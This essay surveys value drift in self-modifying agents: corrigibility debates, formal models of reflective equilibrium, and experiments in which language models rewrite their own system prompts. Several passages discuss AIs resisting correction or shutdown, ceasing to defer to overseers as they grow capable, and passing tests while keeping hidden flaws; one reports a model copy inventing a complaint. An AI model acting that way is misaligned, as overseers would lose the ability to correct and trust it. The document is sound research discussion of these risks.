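Small errors in a value's weight can cancel out, but an agent may also lose the value completely. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015), Armstrong argued that noise is likely to make moral reflection stop too early. A person stops reflecting once her values are consistent and she has no further urge to change them. If a mistake leaves her values unsettled, she keeps reflecting and may correct it, but if it happens to leave them consistent, she stops without correcting it.

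His example is someone who values both the preservation of human cultures and the freedom of individuals. These values conflict, and dropping one would be much easier than carefully reconciling them. If she dropped one, by mistake or out of impatience, her values would be simpler and more consistent, and the missing value would be unlikely to come back. She might also become so attracted to some possible future that she overwrote her own objections to it.

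Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of permanently losing a certain value in each round of revision. The chance that it still has the value after 50 rounds is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent. If it began with ten such values, it would have fewer than four left on average. If more careful copying cut the risk to 1 per cent per round, each value would have a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 rounds, but given enough rounds the agent would still lose them all.

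The result is very different if something can restore a lost value. If each round carries a 2 per cent chance of losing the value and, once it is lost, an 18 per cent chance of recovering it, the agent has the value about 90 per cent of the time in the long run. But an agent that judges only by its present preferences has no reason to restore a value it no longer holds.

One commenter proposed that an agent should never resolve an inconsistency by making its morality less complex. Armstrong had similarly suggested that the final values should be about as complex as human ones. Another commenter doubted that anyone could separate becoming more consistent from becoming less complex. For example, a person who applies one moral code to her own race and another to everyone else would make her morality both simpler and more consistent by adopting a single code. A rule against simplification would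 preserve her prejudice along with the values worth keeping.

People also lose values through neglect. A commenter observed that Westerners generally no longer honour their ancestors, although doing so fits reasonably well with their other values. Honouring them takes effort, and the ancestors aren't there to object when people stop. A safeguard that only checks for contradictions would miss this kind of loss.

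### Agents that want correction

A living overseer can complain about an AI's errors, and Christiano (2017) argued in *Corrigibility* that an AI which wants its overseer to correct it will tend to repair those errors itself. He uses "corrigible" broadly, to describe an AI that is willing to accept new goals and also helps people find out whether they built the right AI, keeps them informed about what it is doing, and helps them stay in control.

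An ordinary agent that inherits a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will build successors with the same distortion. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the *overseer's* preferences, even though its own estimate of them is wrong. It can know that she would like the estimate to improve without knowing exactly what she wants. Suppose her weight on other people's welfare is 0.30 and the agent believes it is 0.40. The agent can ask, learn that its estimate is too high, and build a successor that estimates 0.38. Repeating this gives the shrinking column of the table at the start of this section.

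Christiano concluded that designers need only land somewhere in a broad basin around acceptable outcomes, without matching human values exactly. He compared the AI's development to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than along a balance beam. He called this a simplification, because some small changes to a mind would still take it out of the basin, and designers would have to build AIs that were unlikely to make those changes.

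Such an agent's wish to learn and serve the overseer's preferences stays fixed while its other preferences change. It resembles the assistant whose fixed goal was to serve whichever drink the user preferred. Copying errors shrink because the overseer holds a second copy of the values, outside the agent, and can notice when the agent is missing a value.

The agent can also lose its disposition to listen to the overseer. If it has a 2 per cent chance of losing it each round, it has a 64 per cent chance of losing it within 50 rounds. A late loss would do less harm than an early one. If an error starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 20 per cent each round, an agent that stopped listening after two rounds would keep an error of 0.064, while one that stopped after twenty would keep about 0.001. A late loss could still be serious if the overseer changed her mind afterwards or the agent faced questions she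 had never considered.

### Why the disposition might not last

In 2015 Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong used the goal-preservation argument to conclude that designers would have to do something special to make an AI accept correction. Christiano answered that his agents are an exception because they act on the overseer's short-term preferences, which include a preference about whether the agent protects its goals. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because she wants it to.

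This works only if the agent cares about her wishes directly. Some designs would have an AI accept correction because it is unsure what people value. In an example from *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the AI asks whether people really want the universe filled with paperclips, and changes its plan when they react with horror. Yudkowsky objects that this AI will stop deferring once it thinks it has learned all it can from people. If its method of inferring their values is slightly biased, it will then be confident of a slightly wrong answer. Christiano agreed that an AI which accepts correction only because doing so serves its long-term values could become an adversary if those values diverged slightly from people's.

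Yudkowsky also thought that only a human would find it easy to predict what an overseer would object to. Christiano replied that any kind of mind would find it easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to invent a plan that does. He expected more capable AIs to be better at this judgement.

Yudkowsky also warned that an AI might behave well while it was less intelligent than people, then reconsider the principle it had been following once it was more intelligent and do something extreme. He wanted a principle simple enough for people to write down and check. Christiano didn't expect the AI to reconsider corrigibility as an explicit principle, because he thought it would be part of how the AI reasoned. But he conceded that an AI that learns corrigibility from examples may fail in situations unlike those examples. An AI that keeps improving itself will keep getting into such situations.

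### Correction as the only goal

*0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. An AI that also wants to make the world better has a reason to resist anyone who might stop it. Harms thought that corrigibility, unlike almost every other useful goal, gives an AI no reason to protect the goal from change, so a nearly corrigible AI should help people make it more corrigible. He disagreed with Christiano, who expected that training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences would produce corrigibility by itself. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applied the proposal to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems. Such a model's overriding aim would be to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control it.

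Harms also saw a force in the other direction. He thought deferring to others is "anti-natural" for a goal-directed agent, so an AI might gradually learn to do it less. He didn't know which tendency would be stronger, and so whether the error in the disposition itself would shrink or grow. Under the proposal, the result also depends on the people in charge, because a perfectly corrigible AI would move towards a cruel overseer's preferences as readily as towards a kind one's.

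Wei Dai asked in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) whether an AI aimed directly at human values might also have a basin of attraction. The answer seems to depend on which values the AI gets right. An AI that had most human values and sincerely wanted its moral mistakes corrected could improve, but one that lacked only that desire would preserve its mistakes.

In late 2025, Jeremy Gillen argued against the idea of a basin in his essay *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He compared AI developers to engineers who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They will soon fix every leak they can see. After that, they will learn nothing from more lake tests and will need a theory of storms, salt and rust. The storm stands for the situation after an AI has helped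 with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with its engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does.

Suppose that half of an initial error of 0.10 shows up in tests and half does not. If each round of repair removes a fifth of the remaining visible error, ten rounds reduce it from 0.050 to 0.005, while the hidden error stays at 0.050. The tests now find almost nothing wrong, but more than half of the original error remains. Training can make this worse, because an AI trained not to show a bad behaviour may learn to pass the test while keeping whatever caused the behaviour.

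Gillen gives examples of flaws that would stay hidden. An AI might defer only when it thinks its overseer knows more than it does, and so stop deferring as it becomes more capable. Or it might behave well out of habits that it drops once it examines them. Good intentions wouldn't help the AI much, because it would be guessing about its future self, as its engineers are. He points out that Yudkowsky's original idea of corrigibility, an AI that understands it may be flawed, doesn't include a basin of attraction around corrigibility itself, so engineers would have to get that property right the first time. They could then use it to correct the rest.

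A commenter suggested that the AI might notice a problem as it arose and report it before its loyalties changed. Gillen agreed that this could happen but thought most such changes would be quick, because people usually realize all at once that they don't endorse a habit. The commenter answered that people often take years to break such a habit, and often lose their religion in stages, as their suspicions grow. Gillen accepted the comparison with religion, in which the engineers are like a pastor trying to catch the doubts in time. How much warning an AI would give is an empirical question, and neither had data on it.

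In November 2025 Harms added warnings to his earlier posts and accepted that the picture of a basin makes the task look easier than it is. Two AIs can be very similar in how readily they accept correction but very different in design. Getting from one to the other might mean building an almost entirely new mind, and a change that large could undo the progress already made. This objection applies to any claim that errors shrink, because a distance that is short by one measure can be long by another. Harms also withdrew his mathematical definition of corrigibility after finding that it would reward an agent for making itself impossible to correct. He still thought corrigibility was a better target than human values.

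Few people have tested any of this. According to the summary of Robert Wiblin's October 2025 interview with Harms, there has been essentially no empirical work on making corrigibility an AI's only goal, and there are no benchmarks or training runs. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a procedure for making an AI accept updates to its goals. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent an update without giving anything up. It then receives that much reward anyway, so it gains nothing by preventing the update. This removes a motive to resist correction, but somebody still has to notice the error and supply the right update.

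A direct test of Christiano's claim would start with a model that has a slightly wrong picture of what its overseer wants. That model would help train a successor, which would help train another, and the experimenters would measure the error in each. They would need to include situations the overseer had never checked, because Gillen expects the errors to survive there.

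## Whether different starting points reach the same end

An AI that repaired every copying error would end up with the values its overseer wanted it to have. Another overseer might want different values and get a different AI by the same method. The two overseers might come to agree if they thought hard enough about what they value. Philosophers' usual account of such thinking is *reflective equilibrium*, a term from the political philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains it as adjusting judgements and principles to fit each other while taking account of relevant arguments and theories.

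Suppose a doctor believes that lying is always wrong. She also judges it right to tell a dying man that his son is safe, although the son has just been killed. She can give up the judgement, or amend the principle to allow lies that spare people pointless distress. But the amended principle would allow her to tell a patient with untreatable cancer that he is well, which she thinks is wrong, so she has to revise the principle or a judgement again. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgements agree.

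In a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person has only removed inconsistencies from the judgements she began with. In a *wide* one, she has also considered rival principles, the arguments for them and the relevant science, and may have changed her mind completely. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish considering all of these. If an agent rewrote its preferences to fit its considered judgements, the search for reflective equilibrium would be its update rule, and the equilibria would be fixed points.

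### Settling, routes and agreement

People who say that reflection converges may be making any of these claims:

- **Settling:** each agent's reflection comes to an end.
- **Route independence:** an agent with given starting values would end in the same place whatever route its reflection took.
- **Agreement:** agents with different starting values end in the same place.

Agents under the identity rule settle, but on different preferences. The academic with the circular ranking of contracts could settle on any of three rankings, so he lacks route independence. Rawls accepted that even one person might have several equilibria, and that the course of her reflection might determine which one she reached.

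Agents can also lose all trace of their starting values without settling on new ones. Suppose each argument a woman hears for impartiality moves the weight she gives other people's welfare halfway to 1, and each argument for putting her family first moves it halfway to 0.2. If she keeps hearing the two kinds of argument in turn, her weight ends up alternating between about 0.73 and 0.47. The same would happen to anyone else who responded this way to the same arguments in the same order, whatever weight they started with.

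If agents with different values would reach the same end whatever routes they took, then where each agent ends up does not depend on its route. But people may also agree because they all took the same route. Students who learn ethics from the same textbook, in the same order, may reach conclusions that students with a different textbook would not. People who have influenced one another may also have taken similar routes, so their agreement is weak evidence that everyone would agree.

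### The case for a shared end

Moral realism gives the most direct reason to expect agreement. If there are moral truths and people can detect them, reflection may lead people with different starting views to similar conclusions. Two surveyors with different initial guesses about a mountain's height likewise end up with similar figures because they are measuring the same mountain. Some advocates of reflective equilibrium think it provides evidence of moral truth, though they needn't claim it always does.

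Michael Smith connects realism with agreement more closely. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, read him as holding that moral realism can be true only if rational inquirers would converge on a common moral view. Smith holds that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, and that all fully rational people would want the same things in the same circumstances. He thinks reasoning alone would bring people to agree, as it does when mathematicians who made different conjectures accept the same proof.

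The history of moral disagreement gives this some support. Many people who defended slavery had false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and many had money at stake. A person who corrected her factual mistakes, ignored her own interests and applied her principles consistently would probably give up many of the views that divide her from others. This is a reason to expect reflection to reduce disagreement, but not to end it.

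Yudkowsky had the more modest hope that people's extrapolated wishes might cohere, because people have similar brains and face similar problems. He wasn't relying on agreement among all rational agents, and he didn't expect a paperclip maximiser to come to share human values. He wanted the AI to ask what people would want if, among other things, they "had grown up farther together", and to act where those wishes cohered. He thought opposition should be able to block an action more easily than support could authorise it. Partial agreement would still be useful under this proposal, since people might never agree about religion but still agree that nobody should turn the Earth into paperclips.

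### The case for many ends

A paperclip maximiser that learned every fact and removed every inconsistency would just become better at making paperclips. Knowledge and consistency don't determine which consistent set of goals an agent has. To conclude that all rational agents would agree, one must also assume that full rationality restricts what an agent wants for its own sake. The two sides disagree about this assumption, which Smith's view requires. Those who reject it can still expect people to agree on many things, but only because people happen to be alike.

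One person's reflection may not lead to a single result either. On a popular view, what is good for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. If she had a utility function written in her brain, one could idealise her by giving her more knowledge and leaving the function alone. But her values are a mixture of feelings, habits and opinions that often conflict, and idealisation is supposed to make them coherent. She can't simply require it to preserve her ranking of outcomes, because she doesn't yet have a complete one.

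Suppose a woman can spend ten years in a monastery or ten years in an emergency ward before deciding what to value. She would come to prize detachment in the monastery and close ties to other people in the ward, and she would learn nothing false in either place. She could do both, but the first would affect how she interpreted the second. Asking her ideal self which order to choose doesn't help, because each order would produce a different candidate for that self, and each candidate would recommend the order that produced her. Her present opinion about how to reflect gives a definite answer, but that opinion is one of those she hoped to improve.

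To learn everything relevant, including what both places have to teach, she would need a mind far larger than any human's, and engineers could enlarge hers in many ways that led to different values. More ordinary choices raise the same difficulty. Someone who reflects alone for years may become bored or strange, and someone who reflects in company may say what wins respect. An AI adviser would have to choose the order and wording of the arguments. Anyone setting up the procedure has to make these decisions with the values she has before it starts.

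Some writers conclude that people must partly create their values. A person who stays open to every argument may never feel finished, even with unlimited time and perfect advisers. At some point, she has to treat certain commitments as her own and stop reconsidering them. When she stops may depend on her temperament as much as on what she has learned.

Each person may have a right way to reflect, even if people who reflect correctly end up with different values. This is a middle position between one correct set of values for everyone and none for anyone. It allows that a person could settle, by a stable process, on values that are wrong for her. Under moral realism too, the values people agree on may not be correct, since their reflection might never reach some moral truths. Someone who begins with an unshakeable belief in killing at random may still hold it in equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia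 of Philosophy compares such a person to a scientist whose unshakeable creationism spoils her results. Her bad results are no evidence against there being facts of the matter in biology.

The monastery example shows that we can't assume route independence, but it leaves open how much routes matter, since the two versions of the woman might disagree about detachment and agree about nearly everything else. Formal models can show what follows from particular rules of reflection, but they can't settle how much routes matter for real people.

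### A procedure that always settles

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a model in which an agent holds judgements and a theory made up of principles. Both come from a fixed list of sentences, and fixed logical arguments connect the sentences. The agent takes turns choosing the best theory for its present judgements and the best judgements for its present theory. It stops when neither step changes anything. In their main examples, "best" means the highest value of

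0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

*Account* measures how well the theory's implications match the judgements. *Systematicity* is higher when few principles imply many sentences. *Faithfulness* falls when the agent drops or reverses judgements it started with, but not when it adds new ones. Each measure has a maximum of 1.

One of their examples has seven sentences, which can be read as two rival principles, P and Q, and five judgements.

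| Judgement | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Implies it | Leaves it open |
| 2 | Implies it | Contradicts it |
| 3 | Implies it | Implies it |
| 4 | Contradicts it | Implies it |
| 5 | Leaves it open | Implies it |

An agent starts by accepting all five judgements. The table gives one possible run, with scores calculated from the formula.

| Step | Theory | What happens to the five judgements | Score |
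|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a theory | Q and judgement 1 | Accepts all five | 0.970 |
| Revise judgements | Q and judgement 1 | Rejects 2 | 0.987 |
| Choose a theory | Q alone | No change | 0.991 |
| Revise judgements | Q alone | Drops 1, so accepts 3, 4 and 5 | 0.992 |

But at the first step, P with judgement 5 would have had the same score as Q with judgement 1, and the program breaks ties at random. If it had picked P, the agent would have ended up accepting judgements 1, 2 and 3 and rejecting 4, also with a score of 0.992. The same starting judgements can lead to two equilibria that contradict each other. If the agent had begun by rejecting judgement 4, P and Q would not have been symmetric, and it would have ended with P.

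Beisbart and colleagues prove that every run of their procedure eventually stops changing. The agent makes a change only if it raises the score, so it can't return to a state it has left. Because the list of sentences is finite, it must eventually run out of improvements. In the theory of chosen preferences, a rising score kept people from returning to earlier preferences in much the same way.

The agent may still stop short of the best state, because at each step it revises either its theory or its judgements, but not both. From 500 random starting points in this example, 95 per cent of runs ended at the highest score available. In three quarters of those, the theory implied exactly the judgements the agent held, which is called a *full* equilibrium. When the three weights were varied at random, 88 per cent of runs reached the highest score, and 65 per cent of those ended in a full equilibrium.

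The model leaves out new questions that come up during reflection, differences in how firmly the agent holds its judgements, and other people. It also assumes that the agent can search every possible theory. The most important omission for a self-modifying agent is that it cannot revise the weights. The proof that the agent settles depends on a fixed standard. An agent that judged by one standard today and another tomorrow might approve of every change and still go in circles, like the restless worker with two jobs.

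However, the model links the endpoint to the start, as Armstrong wanted when he criticised local stopping conditions. A larger weight on faithfulness would strengthen this link. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method, the topic or the person should determine that weight. Two people who chose different weights might end in different places even if they started with the same judgements.

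### Thousands of random starts

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the model to test how often agents end in the same place. He gave account a weight of 0.55 and systematicity 0.35, a combination that often produces full equilibria. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments connecting seven sentences, and paired each with two random sets of starting judgements. He counted only runs that ended in a full equilibrium with the highest possible score, because defenders of reflective equilibrium could say that agents with lower-scoring results disagreed only because they had stopped too soon.

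Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one such equilibrium. Of these, 10,440, or 77 per cent, led to only one, however the program broke its ties. This supports route independence fairly well, although routes in this model can differ only in how ties are broken. Paired starting points led to the same equilibrium much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one equilibrium, 648, or 27 per cent, led to the same one.

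Reflection can bring agents' judgements closer together without making them the same. Freivogel called two sets of judgements *compatible* if someone could hold both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs in his comparison rose from 7 per cent before reflection to 31 per cent afterwards. However, 17 per cent of the pairs that were compatible at the start became incompatible, because each agent had adopted a simple theory that contradicted the other's.

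He also took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting judgements for each. In a typical case, 870 of these reached a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. This answers critics who feared there might be as many equilibria as starting points. But in all 30 cases, every sentence was true according to some equilibrium and false according to another.

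According to Freivogel, the agents converged mainly because of systematicity. When he raised its weight, more of the resulting pairs were compatible. The agents agreed more because they shared a preference for simple theories, which was built into the procedure rather than discovered by following it. Agreement of this kind may involve giving up things the agents value. The person who valued both the preservation of cultures and individual freedom could make her values simpler by dropping one of them. If everyone did the same, they might agree more because they valued fewer things.

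These simulations test how far shared logic and a shared preference for simplicity can bring agents to agree. They can't test moral realism, because the sentences have no content and nothing in the model corresponds to a moral truth that agents might detect. The agents also never learn that others disagree with them. Freivogel expects that real people who noticed a sharp disagreement would reconsider, so an apparent equilibrium might not last. It is also unclear how the figures would change with more sentences. He mentions an application of reflective equilibrium to the ethics of precaution that used more than a hundred sentences, and he expects larger cases to have more ties and more possible endpoints.

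### Agents with the same intuitions

Baumgaertner and Lassiter modelled reflection as something people do one case at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each case has five features that are either present or absent, which gives 32 cases. An agent's rule consists of a paradigm case and a *tolerance*, the share of features in which another case may differ from the paradigm and still fall under the rule. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent must choose how to respond.

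Suppose the rule covers which strangers a person ought to help. Her paradigm is a stranger who is nearby, blameless, in great need, asking for help and easy to help, and the rule still applies to someone who differs from the paradigm in one of these ways. She then considers someone who differs in two, because he is far away and hard to help. Under her rule she needn't help him, but she feels that she should.

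| Her response | New paradigm | Differences allowed | Should she help someone far away who is to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the paradigm | Far away, otherwise the same | 1 | Yes |
| Changes it another way | Expensive to help, otherwise the same | 1 | No |
| Raises the tolerance | Unchanged | 2 | Yes |
| Gives up the intuition | Unchanged | 1 | No |
| Postpones the case | Unchanged | 1 | No |

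In the last column, the stranger fits the original paradigm in every other way, and she has no intuition about him. Her response to one conflict therefore decides her answer to a different question. In this model the answer is permanent, because agents may not change a rule in ways that would reverse an earlier verdict. If a postponed case comes back, the agent no longer has an intuition about it, so an agent considers each case at most twice. These restrictions guarantee that every agent settles on an equilibrium. There are 128 possible equilibria, not counting the trivial ones of accepting or rejecting everything.

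The simulations put ten agents in each group and counted how many different equilibria they reached. When the agents began with different rules, the average was close to ten. They reached fewer equilibria when they all began with the same rule, but the number rose with the share of cases that came with intuitions. Even though the agents shared these intuitions, each additional one could conflict with the rule, and the agents could respond to that conflict differently.

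Few equilibria remained when the agents shared a starting rule, a usual way of resolving conflicts, an order of importance for the five features, the number of intuitions and the order of the cases. Even then, agents who chose their responses at random did worst. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people share so much. They also made the intuitions more orderly, so that an agent felt inclined to accept only cases with a certain feature. This helped when 2 per cent of cases had intuitions, but made no visible difference when more than 10 per cent did.

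Agents who usually changed their tolerance agreed more often than those who changed their paradigm, because a fixed paradigm leaves only four tolerances between the extremes and so fewer ways to differ. But some of them lowered their tolerance so far that they accepted no cases, not even the paradigm. A method can therefore produce agreement by leaving people few options, even when the view they reach isn't sensible.

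The results count more strongly against route independence than against agreement between people with different values. Ten agents who begin with the same rule and the same intuitions are in effect one agent following ten routes, and they often end in different places. However, the model doesn't let an agent reconsider its verdicts, which may exaggerate the effect of early choices. A real person who noticed that her answer depended on which case she had considered first might reconsider both the answer and her verdict on that case. Baumgaertner and Lassiter left out reconsideration because it would have removed the guarantee that each agent settles. They argue that their simplifications otherwise favour equilibrium, so real people should find it harder to reach.

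Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents also never talk to one another. They suspect that communication would produce agreement faster and more reliably, since judges follow precedent, teachers tell students which answer most people accept, and philosophers read the same articles. Yudkowsky's condition that people had grown up farther together would allow for such influence. But communication could produce agreement without route independence. If everyone followed one persuasive person, for example, a different starting point for her might have led them all to a different end.

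### Whether reflection needs an end

Some philosophers doubt that reflection has to finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view inspired by Socrates, who helped his pupils turn vague hunches into definite beliefs. On this view, people can clarify their moral ideas, notice conflicts between them and revise them without reaching a resting point, just as scientists revise their theories without expecting a final one. People should ask whether each change was made for good reasons, and asking where the changes lead is a distraction.

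The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that when two people reach different equilibria, each should retrace the other's steps. They can ask whether they began with different judgements, revised them differently or considered different principles, and whether either now thinks she made a mistake. If neither does, both may be justified in their views. Scanlon regards this as pluralism rather than relativism, because the judgement that two views are equally well supported can be objective.

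One reply is that a series of good changes can have a bad result. Mahatma Armstrong had a reason for each change he made, and he ended up wanting to destroy all life. His critics found mistakes in his reasoning, but some of them looked for mistakes only because they disliked the result. People often learn that a method is faulty by seeing its results, and they would lose that check if they agreed in advance to ignore them.

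Beisbart and colleagues describe the same disagreement in terms of their model. On one view, people are justified because they followed the right rules, wherever those lead. On the other, rules are good only if they tend to lead to good states. They found the second view more plausible at first sight, and they judged their own rules by how often these reached the highest score. But they also suggest combining the two views by adding conditions on the process to the definition of an equilibrium. A person would then have to reach a coherent view and also meet conditions such as not having been manipulated into it. This would exclude the lotus-eaters if somebody had tricked them into eating the lotus, but not if they had eaten it after careful thought.

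The need to act is a harder problem for the view that reflection needs no end. A person can make most decisions with the values she has now and change her mind later, but an AI that has to carry out people's considered wishes may face a decision that nobody can reverse. If their reflection would never settle, the AI needs a rule for acting. It could do only what nearly every reasonable course of reflection would approve, and otherwise keep people's options open. That rule would allow a lot if the different end points had much in common. It would allow almost nothing if they were like the equilibria in Freivogel's 30 cases, which had no sentence they all agreed on.

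## Experiments with language models that edit themselves

An experimenter can easily start a language model from the same instructions many times, let it rewrite them, and check whether it reaches the same values each time. Nobody can repeat years of a person's reflection in this way. The experiments so far change only the text a model reads, not its *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to the text.

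Stroganov ran the most direct test. Six models from four companies each started with an empty system prompt and revised it in rounds. In each round, the model read its current prompt and a note from the previous round, drafted a new prompt, and tested the draft in conversations with a copy of itself. It then either adopted the draft for the next round or ended the run by declaring that it had converged. Runs without such a declaration normally ended after 20 rounds.

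The models worked under three instructions. "Freedom" gave them no goal and allowed them to do nothing. "Happiness" asked them to make themselves happier, and "improvement" asked them to make themselves better, in whatever sense they chose. Each model had three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. The models came out between mid-2024 and late 2025, and all four companies have since released newer ones, so the results may not hold for current models.

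### When the models stopped

| Model | Stopped under freedom | Under happiness | Under improvement | All runs | Average rounds | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 2.8 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 3.0 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 12.6 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% | 13.7 | 15.8% |
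| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% | 17.7 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% | 18.0 | 3.6% |
| All models | 83% | 50% | 39% | 57% | | |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the instruction. That fits the Claude models, which always stopped, and GPT-4o, which almost never did. But the other models responded strongly to the instruction. Together, the non-Claude models stopped in 9 of 12 runs under the freedom instruction, 3 of 12 under happiness and 1 of 12 under improvement. Each model had only three runs per instruction, so one different result would change its stopping rate for that instruction by 33 percentage points.

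The instruction also affects how to interpret a model's decision to stop or keep revising. A model asked to improve itself may keep revising only because it was told to. Continued revision is better evidence of a wish to change when the model is free to choose whether to change, and the models stopped most often in that condition.

Models that rejected more of their own drafts tended to stop sooner. Claude Opus wrote 88 drafts and kept 25, while GPT-4o wrote 252 and kept 243. Part of this link may be automatic, because a model that stops has usually just rejected its last drafts. Gemini was an exception, since it rejected nearly half its drafts but rarely stopped.

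The Claude models also tested more, holding 14 to 18 conversations per round, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 held fewer than 3. In one, a copy of Claude Opus complained that the word "sycophancy" appeared several times in its prompt. When the tester pointed out that the word wasn't there, the copy admitted that it had made this up. GPT-4o's follow-up questions rarely caught anything, because each one changed the subject. Careful testing didn't guarantee that a model would stop editing itself. Under improvement, Grok-4 reused old test questions 37 times, far more than any other model, to check that earlier gains had lasted, and it never stopped editing.

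### Runs that did not settle

To see whether a run would stop by itself after more than 20 rounds, Stroganov let one GPT-4o run under improvement continue to 101 rounds, and it still hadn't stopped. For most of the run the prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words, but in a typical round about 30 per cent of its distinct words were new. In round 50, for example, GPT-4o kept the same eight sections, changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" to "Dynamic", and described the result as a "remarkable evolution".

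Grok-4 instead added to its prompts. In the improvement runs, the prompts became lists of good causes. Some late rounds added only a word or two, such as "health literacy", which its output described as a genuine step forward. A technical limit ended these runs after 18 or 19 rounds.

In the happiness condition, GPT-5.1 repeatedly wrote permission to feel good into its own prompts, which grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800. By round 20, one prompt included the line "You are not here to optimize yourself". The model had described satisfaction in Frankfurt's sense, but it was not satisfied in that sense.

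Gemini-3 Pro looped through the same themes, though its wording changed a great deal every round. In one happiness run it was the Weaver in round 14, the Gardener in round 15, the Resonator in round 16, the Prism in round 17 and the Weaver again in round 19. Each character explained what was wrong with the one before. The Gardener objected that a tapestry is dead and can't grow, and the Resonator found the Gardener's responsibilities a burden. If these explanations express preferences, Gemini's ranking was circular, like that of the academic who kept swapping contracts. It may have kept changing because, like the academic who remembers only his latest trade, it received a note only from the previous round.

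*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, an earlier study from 2024, suggested that more capable models would repair circular preferences. It asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of cards from the deck-building game Dominion, using 50 random sets of six cards, and checked the answers for circular preferences. GPT-4 had far fewer than GPT-3.5-turbo. When shown a circular preference and asked whether it wanted to remove it, GPT-4 chose removal every time, under all six wordings of the question. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes chose to keep it.

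This weakly supports Armstrong's claim that agents have a reason to get rid of inconsistent preferences. GPT-4 only said that it would remove the circle, and it did not change. A player also wants cards in order to win, so a circular ranking of cards may show confusion about strategy instead of a conflict in what the player wants. Stroganov's models could act on their choices, and Gemini's loop shows that a newer model than GPT-4 can still go in circles when nobody points the circle out. Neither study tests whether a model would repair a circle unprompted if it had been losing something because of it.

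### What happened to the stated values

Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first prompt onwards. Stroganov searched the 134 prompts written under freedom for words about domination, deception and seeking power, and found none. Words about harm appeared only in instructions to avoid or refuse it, or to support people in a crisis.

The stated values still changed. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all the vocabulary it had used for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. GPT-4o and Gemini added and removed such words at about the same rate. The Claude models mostly removed them because they were shortening their prompts. In one Claude Sonnet run under happiness, the prompt went from 269 words to 371, then 188, 73, 50 and finally 8: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Sonnet decided that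 instructions about how to apply values were unnecessary, and stopped.

This looks like Armstrong's worry that an agent will simplify its values and then be content with what is left. The eight-word prompt doesn't mention being helpful or admitting uncertainty. But Sonnet found no loss of ability when it tested the prompt in more than 15 situations, probably because its training supplied what was missing. An agent whose values were all stored in its file would have lost both values.

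To find out where the values came from, Stroganov asked each model about its values without any system prompt or editing. Gemini was no longer available, but the other five models had all ended their runs with prompts closer to their own unedited answers than to any other model's. This suggests that the models were mainly writing down values they already had from training. The differences were small, though, from 0.03 for Grok-4 to 0.17 for GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison used only 14 families of words, and most of the unedited answers contained 11 to 13 of them.

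The final prompts of any one model also resembled each other more than they resembled those of other models. On average, two prompts from the same model shared 59 per cent of the word families found in either prompt, compared with 48 per cent for two prompts from different models. So the models ended in somewhat different places, which fits the view that an agent's endpoint depends on its starting point. The figures are weaker evidence on whether one model would reach the same end by different routes, because the 59 per cent includes pairs of runs under different instructions, which might be expected to differ.

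All the runs also began from an empty prompt, so they can't show how wide a range of starting prompts would lead to each endpoint. An experimenter could test that by giving Claude Opus a prompt that praised secrecy, for example, and seeing whether its edits led back to honesty.

### Whether the revisions helped

Stroganov checked a sample of the revisions made under improvement. For each one, he took a question from the model's own tests and had the model answer it again, once with the old prompt and once with the new. The same model, given the old prompt, then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced each. It judged each pair in both orders, and its verdict counted only if it chose the same answer both times.

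The table separates a model's first prompt, which replaced an empty one, from its later revisions. Each cell gives the number of comparisons in which the judge preferred the new prompt's answer, preferred the old prompt's answer, or gave no consistent verdict.

| Model | First prompt: new, old, neither | Later revisions: new, old, neither |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
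| GPT-5.1 | 0, 2, 0 | 3, 6, 7 |
| Grok-4 | 0, 1, 0 | 4, 3, 12 |
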